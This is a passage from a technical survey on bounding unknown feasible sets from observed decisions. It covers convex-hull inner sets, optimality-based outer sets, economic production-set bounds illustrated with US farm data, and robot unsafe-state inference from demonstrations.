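When decisions have many variables, even a large dataset may leave the feasibility of nearly every new decision undecided. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) cites a finding by Balestriero and colleagues that, with about 100 or more variables, a new data point almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones. Describing decisions by a few relevant features, as in the driving experiment, makes the hull informative again, provided that the constraints depend only on those features.

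### Hulls around all the data

Many recent methods use hulls for a different purpose. They train a model to predict whether an option meets a constraint, then keep the optimizer inside the hull of the training data, where the predictions are more reliable. Maragno and colleagues, for example, looked for cheap food baskets with a palatability score of at least 0.5. With a gradient-boosting model, adding the hull constraint reduced the mean squared error of the predicted score at the chosen baskets from 0.250 to 0.017, but increased the average solution time from about half a second to a minute.

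The hull of all the training data is not an inner set, because the data include options that violate the constraint. In the two-variable example, suppose the data also contained a rejected option at (3, 1). The hull of all six points would include (2.5, 1.25), which is infeasible.

In a paper revised in 2025, Zhu and Burer make the hull stricter by attaching to each data point the measured value of the function that the model predicts. A new option must still be a weighted average of the data points, as in the ordinary hull, but the same weights applied to the measured values must also give the option's predicted value. In their tests, this generally brought predicted and true values closer together than the ordinary hull did. In two stylized problems it also reduced violations of the true constraint, though it didn't guarantee feasibility.

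*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses a new hull at every step. It selects data points near the current solution, fits a simple model of the constraint to them, and moves to the best option that satisfies the model and lies in the hull of those points. In the paper's worked example, an option is feasible if a hidden function is zero or less. The function's value fell from about 0.141 after the first step to 0.032 after the second and 0.020 after the third, so all three solutions were slightly infeasible even though each lay inside a hull.

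If the true set is convex and an observer instead builds the hull only from accepted decisions, the observer doesn't need a predictive model inside the hull. The model is useful outside the hull, where it can estimate whether a decision is feasible but can't guarantee it.

### When the feasible set is not convex

If decisions must be whole numbers, the hull contains fractions that nobody can choose. This is harmless when the other constraints are linear, because the observer can keep only the whole-number options in the hull, which satisfy every hidden inequality by the proof above. Other rules cause more serious errors. Suppose a supplier ships either nothing or at least three pallets, and the observer has seen orders of zero and four. An order of two is a whole number in the hull, but the supplier would refuse it.

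One remedy is to divide the accepted decisions into groups and take the union of the groups' hulls. A solver can handle this with a yes-or-no variable for each group and a constraint that all positive weights belong to a single group. The observer must assume that each group lies within one convex part of the feasible set. A clustering algorithm can't verify this because it groups decisions only by how close together they are. Smaller groups rely less on the assumption but certify fewer options. This loss was slight in the food-basket problem, where Maragno and colleagues used 50 groups and found solutions whose cost was on average within 0.25 percent of the cost with a single hull. Running the groups in parallel cut the computing time by 89 percent.

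Sometimes the data determine the groups. Maragno and colleagues also designed chemotherapy regimens from past clinical trials, using a zero or a one to record whether a regimen included each drug. An average of zeros and ones is zero or one only if all the averaged values agree. A new regimen in the hull can therefore average only past regimens that used exactly the same drugs, so it can have new doses but not a new combination of drugs.

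Outlier detectors can also draw a nonconvex region around the data. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022) describes one based on a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the sample points. An option inside that boundary resembles the accepted decisions but may still be infeasible.

A second remedy is to certify a ball of feasible options around each accepted decision. Suppose an option is feasible when g(x) ≤ 0, and the observer knows that g changes by at most L per unit of distance (a Lipschitz bound). If g equals −m at an accepted decision, every option within distance m/L is feasible. In the two-variable example, the hidden limits correspond to g(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − 2, for which L = 1. At (1, 1), g is −1, so every option within distance 1 is feasible, including (0.5, 1), which the hull leaves undecided. At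 (2, 2), g is 0, so the ball contains only (2, 2) itself.

This method works for feasible sets of any shape, but the observer must know how far each decision is from violating a limit. If the record shows only that a decision was accepted, its radius is zero. The value of L must also come from outside knowledge, such as physics. The steepest change in the measured values is only a lower bound on L, because g may change faster elsewhere.

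Maragno and colleagues enlarge the hull by a distance the user chooses, without such a bound. In tests on a simplified version of the food-basket problem, the average true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 as long as the distance was below 0.25. Many individual baskets could still fall below the limit when the average is close to it, so the result supports the enlarged hull as a practical compromise but not as an inner set.

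The third remedy is to assume that moving in certain directions never makes a feasible option infeasible. For instance, an oncologist who accepts a treatment plan would presumably also accept an otherwise identical plan that delivers less radiation to a healthy organ. Economists call this assumption free disposal and apply it to production data. The resulting inner set, the free disposal hull, contains every option that can be reached from an accepted decision by moving only in those directions. This method doesn't require the feasible set to be convex.

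In the two-variable example, suppose the observer knows that lowering either quantity can't violate a hidden limit. From the single decision (2, 2), the observer can then infer that every smaller pair that meets the known constraints is feasible. These pairs form a region with an area of 3.5, which equals the true feasible set. But if x₁ also had a hidden minimum of 0.5, the observer would wrongly infer by the same reasoning that (0.25, 1) is feasible.

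Free disposal would also have helped in the driving experiment, where all four limits cap bad events. CoCoRL doesn't assume it, so a policy that speeds less often than every demonstrated policy lies outside its hull. Under the assumption, a policy would count as safe if each bad event happened no more often than under some mixture of the demonstrations.

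## Building the outer set from optimality

If a decision was optimal for a known cost, every option with a strictly lower cost must have been infeasible. If we know only that decisions were accepted, we can't conclude that any other option is infeasible, since the decision maker may have had no reason to choose it.

### The half-space behind an optimal decision

Suppose x⁰ minimizes the linear cost c·x over the true feasible set. Every feasible option then costs at least as much as x⁰, so the feasible set lies inside:

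C = {x : c·x ≥ c·x⁰}

C is a half-space whose boundary passes through x⁰ and is perpendicular to c. The options that tie with x⁰ lie on this boundary and may or may not be feasible. This argument works for feasible sets of any shape. Chou and colleagues use it for robots, with trajectories in place of options.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh combine the half-space with the convex hull. They take x⁰ to be the observed decision with the lowest cost and assume that it is optimal. Call a region consistent if linear inequalities describe it, it satisfies the known constraints, it contains every observed decision, and x⁰ is optimal in it. If H is the convex hull of the observed decisions, their lemma says that every consistent region X satisfies:

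H ⊆ X ⊆ C

The first part follows from the hull argument in the previous section. To prove the second, suppose X contained an option outside C. That option would cost less than x⁰, so x⁰ wouldn't be optimal in X, which contradicts the definition of a consistent region.

Let K be the region that the known constraints allow. The intersection C ∩ K contains every observed decision, because each one satisfies the known constraints and none has a lower objective value than x⁰. No other point in C ∩ K has a lower objective value either, so x⁰ is optimal over this region. C ∩ K is therefore consistent. Every other consistent region lies inside both C and K, so C ∩ K is the largest one and hence the outer set. Unlike the outer set in the grid experiment with the U-shaped obstacle, it could be the true feasible set.

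In the two-variable example, C is the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Together with the known constraints, it gives a triangle of area 8 with a corner of area 0.5 removed, so the outer set has an area of 7.5. The inner set has an area of 1, which leaves an area of 6.5 undecided.

The bound fails if the best observed decision isn't optimal. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh also applied their method to 100 daily records of what a dieter ate, covering 26 foods, with two different objectives. Maximizing protein rules out every diet with more protein than the highest-protein day on record, and minimizing sodium rules out every diet with less sodium than the lowest-sodium day. But the records don't establish that the dieter was pursuing either goal. If the dieter would have accepted more protein than the recorded maximum, the protein half-space excludes acceptable diets.

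A valid half-space may not rule out every strange option. When only the known nutrition limits applied, the highest-protein diet included over nine servings of juice and six of sausage. The half-space caps total protein but doesn't limit any single food, so a similarly lopsided diet with less protein could remain in the outer set.

### Removing products of unknowns

The half-space also makes it easier to compute a consistent region. To recover hidden constraints Ax ≥ b, a solver must find values of A and b that make x⁰ optimal. By linear programming duality, this requires nonnegative weights y on the hidden constraints and w on the known constraints Gx ≥ h such that:

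- Aᵀy + Gᵀw = c
- b·y + h·w = c·x⁰

These weights prove that x⁰ is optimal. For any feasible x, the first equation gives c·x = y·(Ax) + w·(Gx). This is at least y·b + w·h, which equals c·x⁰ by the second equation.

A, b and y are all unknown, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Problems with such bilinear terms are generally nonconvex, and a solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

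Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh remove these terms by adding C to the known constraints. This loses nothing, since every consistent region lies inside C anyway. The solver can then give C a weight of one and every other constraint a weight of zero, which satisfies both equations whatever A and b are. Each hidden constraint aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ now has to meet only two conditions:

- aᵢ·xᵏ ≥ bᵢ for every observed decision xᵏ
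- ‖aᵢ‖ = 1, which prevents a meaningless constraint with all coefficients equal to zero

A loss function then selects one of the many regions that qualify.

For the five decisions in the example, the original and reformulated problems gave the same regions. In a second test, with 19 decisions in two variables and six unknown constraints, the solver failed to find the global optimum of the original problem in most cases, so Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh used only the reformulation.

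The requirement that aᵢ have length one is still nonconvex. The experiments instead used constraints whose coefficients sum to 1 or −1, which a solver can handle with a few binary variables. This normalization excludes every constraint whose coefficients sum to zero, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so an analyst who suspects a limit on the difference between two quantities needs a different one.

### The tangent half-space for nonlinear costs

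If the cost is a nonlinear function f, optimality still rules out every option that costs less than x⁰. The remaining options may form a nonconvex region, such as everything outside a circle. If the feasible set is convex, the observer can rule out some of these too.

Take any feasible option x. By convexity, every point on the line segment from x⁰ to x is feasible, so none of these points costs less than x⁰. The cost therefore can't fall at first when moving from x⁰ toward x. In terms of the gradient, this means:

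∇f(x⁰)·(x − x⁰) ≥ 0

The options that satisfy this inequality form what Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi call the tangent half-space. For a linear cost, the gradient is c and the tangent half-space is C. The derivation compares x⁰ only with nearby points, so local optimality is enough.

One of their examples uses the cost x₁² + x₂². Suppose (1, 1) is optimal for this cost. The gradient there is (2, 2), so the tangent half-space is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. It excludes (0, 1.5), even though (0, 1.5) costs 2.25 and (1, 1) costs only 2. Their midpoint, (0.5, 1.25), costs about 1.81. If (0, 1.5) were feasible, convexity would make the midpoint feasible too, and (1, 1) wouldn't be optimal. Without convexity, (0, 1.5) could be feasible, since someone whose only options were (1, 1) and (0, 1.5) would still choose (1, 1).

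A convex cost function never falls below its tangent plane, so every option in the tangent half-space costs at least as much as x⁰. If the known constraints are also convex, their intersection with the tangent half-space is again the largest consistent region. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi can therefore add the half-space to the known constraints and drop the KKT conditions from their inverse problem. If the gradient at x⁰ is zero, x⁰ would be optimal even without constraints, so the decision gives no outer bound.

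With a nonlinear objective, the point that minimizes it over the hull may be one that nobody chose. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi nevertheless treat this point as the optimum. Suppose the observer had seen only (1, 2) and (2, 1). The point in their hull that minimizes x₁² + x₂² is (1.5, 1.5), which gives the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3. This half-space excludes (1, 1), which the true constraints allow. A valid outer bound requires evidence that the point is optimal over the whole feasible set, not just over the hull.

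### Why varied objectives matter

Suppose the observer knows that each of several decisions xᵢ was optimal for its cost cᵢ. If the feasible set was the same each time, it lies inside every half-space cᵢ·x ≥ cᵢ·xᵢ. The outer set is the intersection of these half-spaces with the known constraints.

In the example, suppose the observer learns that (2, 1) maximizes x₁ and (1, 2) maximizes x₂. These facts add the limits x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2:

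| What the observer knows | Area of inner set | Area of outer set |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) maximizes x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 7.5 |
| Also, (2, 1) maximizes x₁ | 1 | 5.5 |
| Also, (1, 2) maximizes x₂ | 1 | 3.5 |

The outer set now equals the true feasible set. The inner set hasn't changed, because the observer has learned why the decision maker chose these options but hasn't seen any new ones. An area of 2.5 remains undecided. All of it is feasible, but the observer can't tell this from the data.

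Observing more decisions with the same linear objective wouldn't have shrunk the outer set, because the optimal value doesn't change and each decision gives the same half-space. A decision the observer has already seen can still be informative under a new objective. If the observer learned only that (2, 2), which maximizes x₁ + x₂, also maximizes 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, the outer set's area would fall from 7.5 to 5.5.

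A new objective can also improve both bounds at once. Someone who maximizes x₁ − x₂ under the true constraints would choose (2, 0). This decision adds another half-space and increases the area of the hull from 1 to 1.5.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, make a similar case for using varied tasks in robotics. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether making a sandwich or clearing the table. A method that learns from demonstrations of a single task may forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of tasks that have different known rewards but share a safety constraint.

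Kim and colleagues also give conditions under which the demonstrations identify a single linear constraint exactly. In d dimensions, a flat boundary with no other known features is determined by d linearly independent points. Here d is the number of state-action pairs, so a problem with 100 states and four actions would need 400 distinct optimal policies. The constraint must also prevent each expert from earning more reward. They consider exact recovery unrealistic in practice, so they aim instead for policies that are about as safe as the expert's and earn at least as much reward.

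Even a wide range of objectives can leave one side of the feasible set unbounded. In an example by Ren and colleagues, two generators have outputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2, which must add up to a demand of 1. The cost is s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₂, where s varies between 0 and 1, so the cheaper generator always meets the whole demand. Suppose the observer doesn't know the demand constraint. Observing the operator's decisions at every value of s shows that total output must be at least 1, because the operator would otherwise have produced less. It doesn't show that total output is also capped at 1, because extra production never lowers the cost. The outer set therefore includes every combination with a total of at least 1.

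Ren and colleagues also let the hidden constraints change with the conditions, as they would if demand varied from day to day. The observer then can't simply intersect the half-spaces, since a limit inferred on one day may not apply on another. Their method assumes a particular form for how the constraints change, and the training problem again contains bilinear terms.

### Changing the known constraints

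A change in the known constraints can be informative even if the objective stays the same. Suppose a temporary rule in the example limits x₂ to 0.5, and the decision maker, still maximizing the sum, chooses (2, 0.5). Every option that obeys the rule and has a sum above 2.5 must then violate a hidden constraint. This includes (3, 0.5), which the original data left undecided. Options with x₂ above 0.5 weren't available under the rule, so the decision doesn't rule them out directly, even if their sum is higher.

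*Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) turns this reasoning into a prediction algorithm. Each day, the algorithm receives a new known constraint, predicts the decision and then receives the actual decision. Under the paper's assumptions, three observed decisions on a straight line show that the line follows an edge of the hidden region. The algorithm divides this line into feasible, infeasible and "questionable" parts, matching the three labels for options.

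When a prediction on a known edge is wrong, the algorithm uses the prediction's objective value to update these parts. If the prediction is better than the actual decision, it must be infeasible. If it is worse, the actual decision extends the feasible part. The algorithm chooses its predictions so that either outcome removes at least half of a questionable interval. This process can end only if the corners of the hidden region have coordinates with a limited number of digits. Jabbari and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no algorithm can guarantee a finite number of mistakes in three or more dimensions.

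### A test of the assumptions

Several decisions with known objectives also allow the observer to test the assumptions. If xⱼ is feasible and xᵢ is optimal for cost cᵢ, then xⱼ can't have a lower cost under cᵢ. For every pair of decisions, it must therefore be true that:

cᵢ·xⱼ ≥ cᵢ·xᵢ

Suppose (1.5, 1.5) is recorded as a decision that maximized x₁. The observed decision (2, 1) has a higher x₁, so at least one assumption is false. Perhaps (2, 1) isn't feasible, (1.5, 1.5) wasn't optimal, the objective was different, or the constraints changed between the two decisions. Economists use a version of this test for firms that face changing prices.

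If any pair fails, no feasible set of any shape can explain the data. If every pair passes and the costs are linear, the intersection of the half-spaces with the known constraints contains every decision and makes each one optimal for its own cost, so at least one feasible set explains the data. If the lowest possible average of Ren and colleagues' loss is above zero, nothing in the chosen class of constraints explains all the data, but a richer class might. To conclude this, the observer must be sure that the solver found the true minimum.

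For nonlinear costs and a convex feasible set, a stricter test checks whether each decision lies in the tangent half-spaces of the others. Suppose (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both said to minimize x₁² + x₂². Each has a cost of 5, so neither is better than the other. But the gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 4), and its dot product with the direction toward (2, 1), which is (1, −1), is −2. The cost therefore falls at first along the segment from (1, 2) to (2, 1). A convex set containing both points also contains this segment, so they can't both be optimal.

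Passing the test doesn't prove the assumptions are true. Suppose the hidden limits were x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 2, and the decision maker chose (2, 1) for some reason other than maximizing x₁. An observer who assumed that (2, 1) maximized x₁ would wrongly exclude (3, 0.5). The test wouldn't reveal the error, because no observed decision has x₁ above 2.

### When the objective is uncertain

If the objective could be anything, the outer set is just the region the known constraints allow. Partial knowledge can still rule out some options. Suppose the observer knows that (2, 2) maximizes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights are positive and neither is more than twice the other. An option is then certainly infeasible only if it beats (2, 2) for every permitted pair of weights. It is enough to check the two extreme cases, so the outer set contains every option that meets the known constraints and at least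 one of these limits:

- 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6
- x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6

This outer set has an area of 11.5, compared with 7.5 when the weights are known to be equal. The option (3, 2) is still certainly infeasible, but (3.5, 1) is now undecided, even though its sum of 4.5 exceeds the sum of 4 for (2, 2). If the observer knows only that both weights are positive, they can rule out only options that are at least as large as (2, 2) in both quantities and larger in at least one.

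Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh suggest another way to handle an unknown cost, which is to let the solver choose c along with the constraints. An expert must then say which decision is optimal, and c must be nonzero because a zero cost makes every option equally good. The half-space for the chosen cost isn't an outer bound, because another cost might fit equally well and allow options outside it.

The convex hull avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to mixtures of past behavior may perform very poorly on a new task. Their own method can allow more behavior, but it requires the reward for each task and a suitable class of constraints. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull eventually contains a best policy, assuming the rewards in new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. The objection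 therefore matters most when there are few demonstrations or when the new task has a kind of goal that none of the demonstrators had.

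## Production sets bounded from prices and quantities

Economists use the same pair of bounds to study firms. A firm's feasible set is its *production set*, which contains every combination of inputs and outputs that its technology allows. An observer rarely knows the technology but can often see what the firm bought, what it produced and the prices it faced. If the firm maximizes profit, the observer knows its objective in each year from that year's prices.

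### Varian's inner and outer bounds

Suppose that in year i a firm uses inputs xᵢ at prices rᵢ to produce outputs yᵢ, which it sells at prices pᵢ. Its profit is pᵢ·yᵢ − rᵢ·xᵢ. The observer assumes that the production set is convex, stays the same every year and allows free disposal, so the firm can always use more of an input or produce less of an output. The two bounds that Varian (1984) derived in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis* are then:

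- **Inner set:** all plans (x, y) for which some nonnegative weights λᵢ that sum to one satisfy Σλᵢxᵢ ≤ x and Σλᵢyᵢ ≥ y
- **Outer set:** all plans (x, y) for which pᵢ·y − rᵢ·x ≤ pᵢ·yᵢ − rᵢ·xᵢ in every year i

The inner set is the convex hull of the observed plans, plus every plan that is more wasteful than one in the hull. It requires no prices. The outer set is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each year's prices.

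The outer set also requires the observed plans to pass the consistency test from the previous section, which Varian calls the weak axiom of profit maximization. The inner set doesn't depend on how the firm chooses its plans. Lambert (1997) explains in *A Programming Approach to Estimate Production Functions* that if the data pass the test, every production set that meets the assumptions and explains the data lies between the two bounds, and neither bound can be tighter.

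For a small example, take a farm that uses fertilizer to grow wheat:

| Year | Wheat price | Fertilizer price | Fertilizer used | Wheat produced | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The data pass the test. At year 2's prices, for instance, the plans from years 1 and 3 would each have earned 3, less than the actual profit of 4. The outer set consists of the nonnegative plans that satisfy y − x ≤ 1, 2y − x ≤ 4 and 3y − x ≤ 9.

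With 6 units of fertilizer, the farm can certainly produce 4.8 tons of wheat, because a weight of 0.6 on year 2 and 0.4 on year 3 gives exactly this plan. It certainly can't produce more than 5 tons, by the inequalities for years 2 and 3. If the true maximum is 2√x tons, the bounds compare with it as follows:

| Fertilizer | Certainly feasible harvest | True maximum | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
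| 2 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 8.33 |

The bounds are tight between the observed plans but much looser at 16 units, where the farm has never operated. There the inner set includes only what the farm could produce by using 9 units as it did in year 3 and wasting the other 7.

### Efficiency bounds when some firms fail the test

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Technical and Allocative Efficiencies in Production*, Maindiratta and Banker (1988) extended Varian's method to data that fail the test because some firms could have earned more by copying another firm's plan. They identified every firm that could not have earned more at the prices it faced by using another observed plan. There is a production set that contains all the observed plans and in which all of these firms maximize profit.

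The inner set still uses every plan, since even a poor choice shows what is feasible. The outer set uses only the inequalities from the firms that pass. Together, the two sets bound the efficiency of the remaining firms.

Suppose a neighboring farm with the same technology used 5 units of fertilizer to produce 3 tons in year 2. It earned 1, but the first farm's year 2 plan would have earned 4, so the neighbor's inequality drops out. Its *technical efficiency* is the smallest fraction θ of its inputs that could have produced the same output. For the inner set, a linear program finds this fraction:

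minimize θ subject to Σλᵢxᵢ ≤ θx, Σλᵢyᵢ ≥ y, Σλᵢ = 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0

The inner set shows that 2.5 units are enough for 3 tons, which gives an efficiency of 0.5. The outer set requires at least 2 units, which gives 0.4. With the true technology, the neighbor needed 2.25 units, so its actual efficiency was 0.45.

The inner set gives the higher score because it leaves less room for improvement. Maindiratta and Banker show that this upper bound equals the score from data envelopment analysis, a management-science method that rates each firm by its distance from the edge of the hull. A data envelopment score is therefore the most favorable rating consistent with the data. Simar and Wilson (2026) list the method among the most widely used nonparametric ways to measure efficiency.

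Ray and Yang (2022), in *Decomposition of Profit Efficiency under Alternative Definitions of Technical Efficiency*, distinguish profit lost to waste (technical inefficiency) from profit lost by choosing a plan that wastes nothing but isn't the most profitable at current prices (allocative inefficiency). The neighbor earned 3 less than the best possible profit. Using 2.5 units instead of 5 would have recovered 2.5 of this, leaving 0.5 as allocative loss. If 2 units had been enough, cutting waste would have recovered the full 3. The total loss is certain in this example, but the data don't determine how much came from waste.

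### US agriculture from 1950 to 1982

Chavas and Cox (1994) applied both bounds to US farm data in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Nonparametric Productivity Analysis*. They treated each year from 1950 to 1982 as a separate farm with six outputs, from small grains to animal products, and nine inputs, including labor, land, energy and fertilizer. They built one inner and one outer set from all 33 years.

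For each year, they calculated the smallest fraction of that year's inputs that could have produced its outputs, and how much more the same inputs could have produced. They assumed that farmers wasted nothing, so any room for improvement meant that that year's technology was worse than the reference technology, which was essentially that of 1982.

| Method | Productivity in 1982 (1950 = 1) |
|---|---|
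| Inner set, scaling inputs or outputs | 1.000 |
| Outer set, scaling inputs | 1.717 |
| Outer set, scaling outputs | 1.859 |
| Christensen–Jorgenson index | 1.652 |

Productivity didn't grow in 32 years when measured against the inner set, but it grew by 72 percent, or about 1.7 percent a year, when measured against the outer set by scaling inputs. This is because the outer set includes producing the outputs of 1950 with 58 percent of that year's inputs.

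The inner set shows that a year could have been improved on only if some mixture of years produced at least as much of every output using less of every input. A year that used less pesticide than any other can't fail this comparison, however much labor it used. With 15 quantities and only 33 observations, every year was on the edge of the inner set. Prices add information because they give the value of extra pesticide relative to the labor it saved.

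Chavas and Cox conclude that many formulas for the technology could fit the data, with little basis for choosing among them. The Christensen–Jorgenson index, a standard productivity measure, relies on one family of these formulas. Its value lies between the bounds, but reporting it alone would hide how much it depends on the formula. Chavas and Cox also caution that the gap between the bounds may be smaller in other industries, since Maindiratta and Banker found tighter bounds in their data.

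### When technology changes between observations

The main objection to these bounds is that they assume a single technology for all observations, which is hard to defend for three decades of farming. Cox, Mullen and Hu (1996) note in *Nonparametric Measures of the Impacts of Public Research Expenditures* that this assumption is implicit in Varian's approach.

Suppose the farm in the example gets better seed in year 4. At the same prices as in year 2, it again uses 4 units of fertilizer but now produces 8 tons and earns 12. The data fail the test even though the farm maximized profit every year. Adding the new plan to the hull would overstate what the farm could do in year 2, and keeping the year 2 inequality would rule out the plan it carried out in year 4.

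The pattern of failures can reveal this problem. Varian (1990) points out in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* that if the more profitable plans mostly come from later years, they may not have been feasible earlier. Lambert found this pattern in US farm data for 1948 to 1983. At a given year's prices, a later year's plan would have been more profitable than the plan chosen that year in 90.8 percent of comparisons, but an earlier year's plan in only 3.5 percent. This pattern also makes zero productivity growth hard to believe, because farmers would have passed up higher profits for decades if the later plans had been feasible all along.

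One solution is to assume only that firms never lose a technology they already have. The inner set for a given year then uses plans from that year and earlier, which are still feasible. The outer set uses inequalities from that year and later, because a later production set contains every earlier one. In the example, the harvest known to be feasible from 6 units in year 2 falls from 4.8 to 4 tons, while the upper limit stays at 5. The outer set for the most recent year has only one inequality, so the bounds are least informative about the limits of current technology.

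Cox and colleagues instead adjust the quantities. They subtract an estimated effect of technical change from each year's inputs and outputs, choosing the smallest adjustments, by least squares, that make the data pass the test. The results then depend on how the analyst chooses among adjustments. In the example, the analyst could subtract 4 tons from year 4's harvest, as if the new seed only raised the yield, or subtract 3 tons and add 2 units of fertilizer, as if the seed also saved fertilizer. Both versions pass the test, but a harvest of 10 tons from 9 units in year 4 is certainly feasible under the first and certainly infeasible under the second.

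Without further restrictions, adjustments can make any data pass, since the analyst could make all the adjusted plans identical, and passing is then not evidence of profit maximization. Researchers therefore often tie the adjustments to outside data. Chavas and Cox (1992), in *A Nonparametric Analysis of the Influence of Research on Agricultural Productivity*, model technical progress as a function of research spending. They estimate that public research takes 30 years to have its full effect on US farm productivity and earns an annual return of 28 percent, compared with 17 percent for private research. When Cox and colleagues applied a similar method to Australian farms, their productivity estimates changed little between versions of the model, but their estimates of which inputs technical change saved were less stable.

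After adjusting the US data, Lambert used the bounds to compare formulas for the technology. He computed upper and lower limits on output for 311 combinations of inputs, then fitted each formula so that as many of its predictions as possible fell within these limits. The simple Cobb–Douglas formula had 66 predictions within the limits, and two more flexible formulas had 100 and 115. The formula with 115 implied a nonconvex production set, so Lambert preferred the one with 100. Bounds can help to rule out a formula, but the reliability of these bounds depended on the adjustments to the data.

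Newer methods let technology differ between firms as well as over time. *Structural identification of productivity under biased technological change* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2022) assumes that firms minimize costs and allows for unobserved productivity differences without requiring technical change to affect all inputs equally. *Prices, Profits, Proxies, and Production* (Aguiar, Allen and Kashaev, 2018) assumes that firms can be ranked by productivity. Its method does not require data on quantities if the analyst observes profits, costs or revenues, along with prices or price proxies.

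### Applying the method outside economics

The inner set is the easiest part to apply in other settings because it requires only feasible decisions and a convex feasible set. Maindiratta and Banker's treatment of inconsistent firms can also be applied to robotics, where an analyst can use a demonstration that is safe but clearly not optimal to build the inner set and exclude it when building the outer set.

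The outer set is harder to transfer to other settings because few of them have anything like market prices. Prices are public, apply to every input and output, and change for reasons outside the firm's control, which gives the observer a series of different known objectives. An oncologist's trade-off between tumor dose and organ dose has no published price. For firms whose prices are unavailable, *Inner and outer approximations of technology* (Leleu, 2013) tests whether observed plans are compatible with technically efficient behavior and derives bounds on the efficiency of those that aren't.

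Even with observed prices, the half-space is valid only if the firm can't influence them. A large producer might keep output low because selling more would reduce the price. An observer who used the current price would wrongly conclude that the larger output was infeasible.

Whether free disposal holds also depends on the setting. A farm can usually leave fertilizer unused, but a power plant can't always cut its emissions without producing less electricity or buying equipment. Treating lower emissions as freely available would put infeasible plans in the inner set. An analyst can drop free disposal and use the ordinary convex hull, which gives a smaller inner set.

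Profit maximization is doubtful even for firms. Zereyesus, Featherstone and Langemeier found in *Farm level Non parametric Analysis of Profit Maximization Behavior with Measurement Error* that every farm in their sample failed Varian's exact test. Tauer found in *Do New York Dairy Farmers Maximize Profits?* that most of 49 dairy farms were only moderately successful at maximizing profit. Varian considers exact optimization implausible and recommends measuring how much profit a firm gave up, with 5 percent as a reasonable threshold for calling it nearly optimal. A firm that gave up less than 5 percent of profit may still have rejected feasible plans that were slightly more profitable, so the exact half-space can exclude part of its true production set.

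## Safe and unsafe states inferred from demonstrated trajectories

If a firm that maximizes profit passed up a more profitable plan, that plan must be infeasible. Trajectories are harder to interpret because each one passes through many states. When a demonstrator passes up a lower-cost trajectory, at least one state on it must be unsafe, but we can't tell which one from its cost. Chou and colleagues (2018) showed how to combine many such trajectories to identify particular unsafe states.

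### Sampling cheaper trajectories

The observer starts with safe, optimal demonstrations, which may come from different tasks in the same environment. The observer also knows the cost, the robot's dynamics (how its state responds to its controls), its control limits, and the start and goal of each task. Only the unsafe set is unknown. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cost of a demonstration.
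2. Sample trajectories that cost less, connect the same start and goal, and obey the dynamics and control limits.
3. Record that each sampled trajectory enters the unsafe set at least once.
4. Work out which states are unsafe in every unsafe set that agrees with the demonstrations and the samples.

The second step, finding lower-cost trajectories, is the hardest because it is itself a planning problem. Chou and colleagues treat a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space and use hit-and-run sampling. The algorithm starts at one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats from the new point. In the limit, the samples spread evenly over the set.

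With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the algorithm can find the permitted distance by solving a quadratic equation. With more complicated dynamics, it has to try a distance and shorten it if the result breaks a condition. In a test with a simulated car that had a limited turning rate, sampling 10,000 trajectories took about two hours, and inferring the unsafe set from them took about four minutes.

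### An integer program over grid cells

To search through possible unsafe sets, Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells. Each cell z has a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program then looks for values that satisfy two kinds of conditions:

- The sum of O(z) over the cells on each demonstration is 0.
- The sum of O(z) over the cells on each sampled cheaper trajectory is at least 1.

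Each solution is one possible unsafe set. To test a cell z, the observer adds the condition O(z) = 0, which marks z as safe, and runs the program again. If no solution remains, the cell is certainly unsafe. This takes at most one run per cell, and the runs can proceed in parallel.

On a grid, the opposite test can't show that an unvisited cell is safe, because marking an extra unvisited cell as unsafe never violates either condition. The only certainly safe cells are those the demonstrations visited.

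### Locating the violation by moving one waypoint

An observer learns little from a long lower-cost trajectory alone. Suppose the trajectory visits ten different cells and the observer knows only that the first and last are safe. The observer can then rule out only the unsafe sets that contain none of the eight middle cells, which are 1 in 256 of the original candidates.

The observer can learn much more by changing a single waypoint of a demonstration. Suppose a robot minimizes path length and goes from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0), a distance of about 2.83. Moving the middle waypoint to (1, 0) gives a path of length 2 that the robot could also have followed. The start and goal are safe because the demonstration visited them, so (1, 0) must be unsafe. A trajectory with only one unknown cell rules out half of the original candidates.

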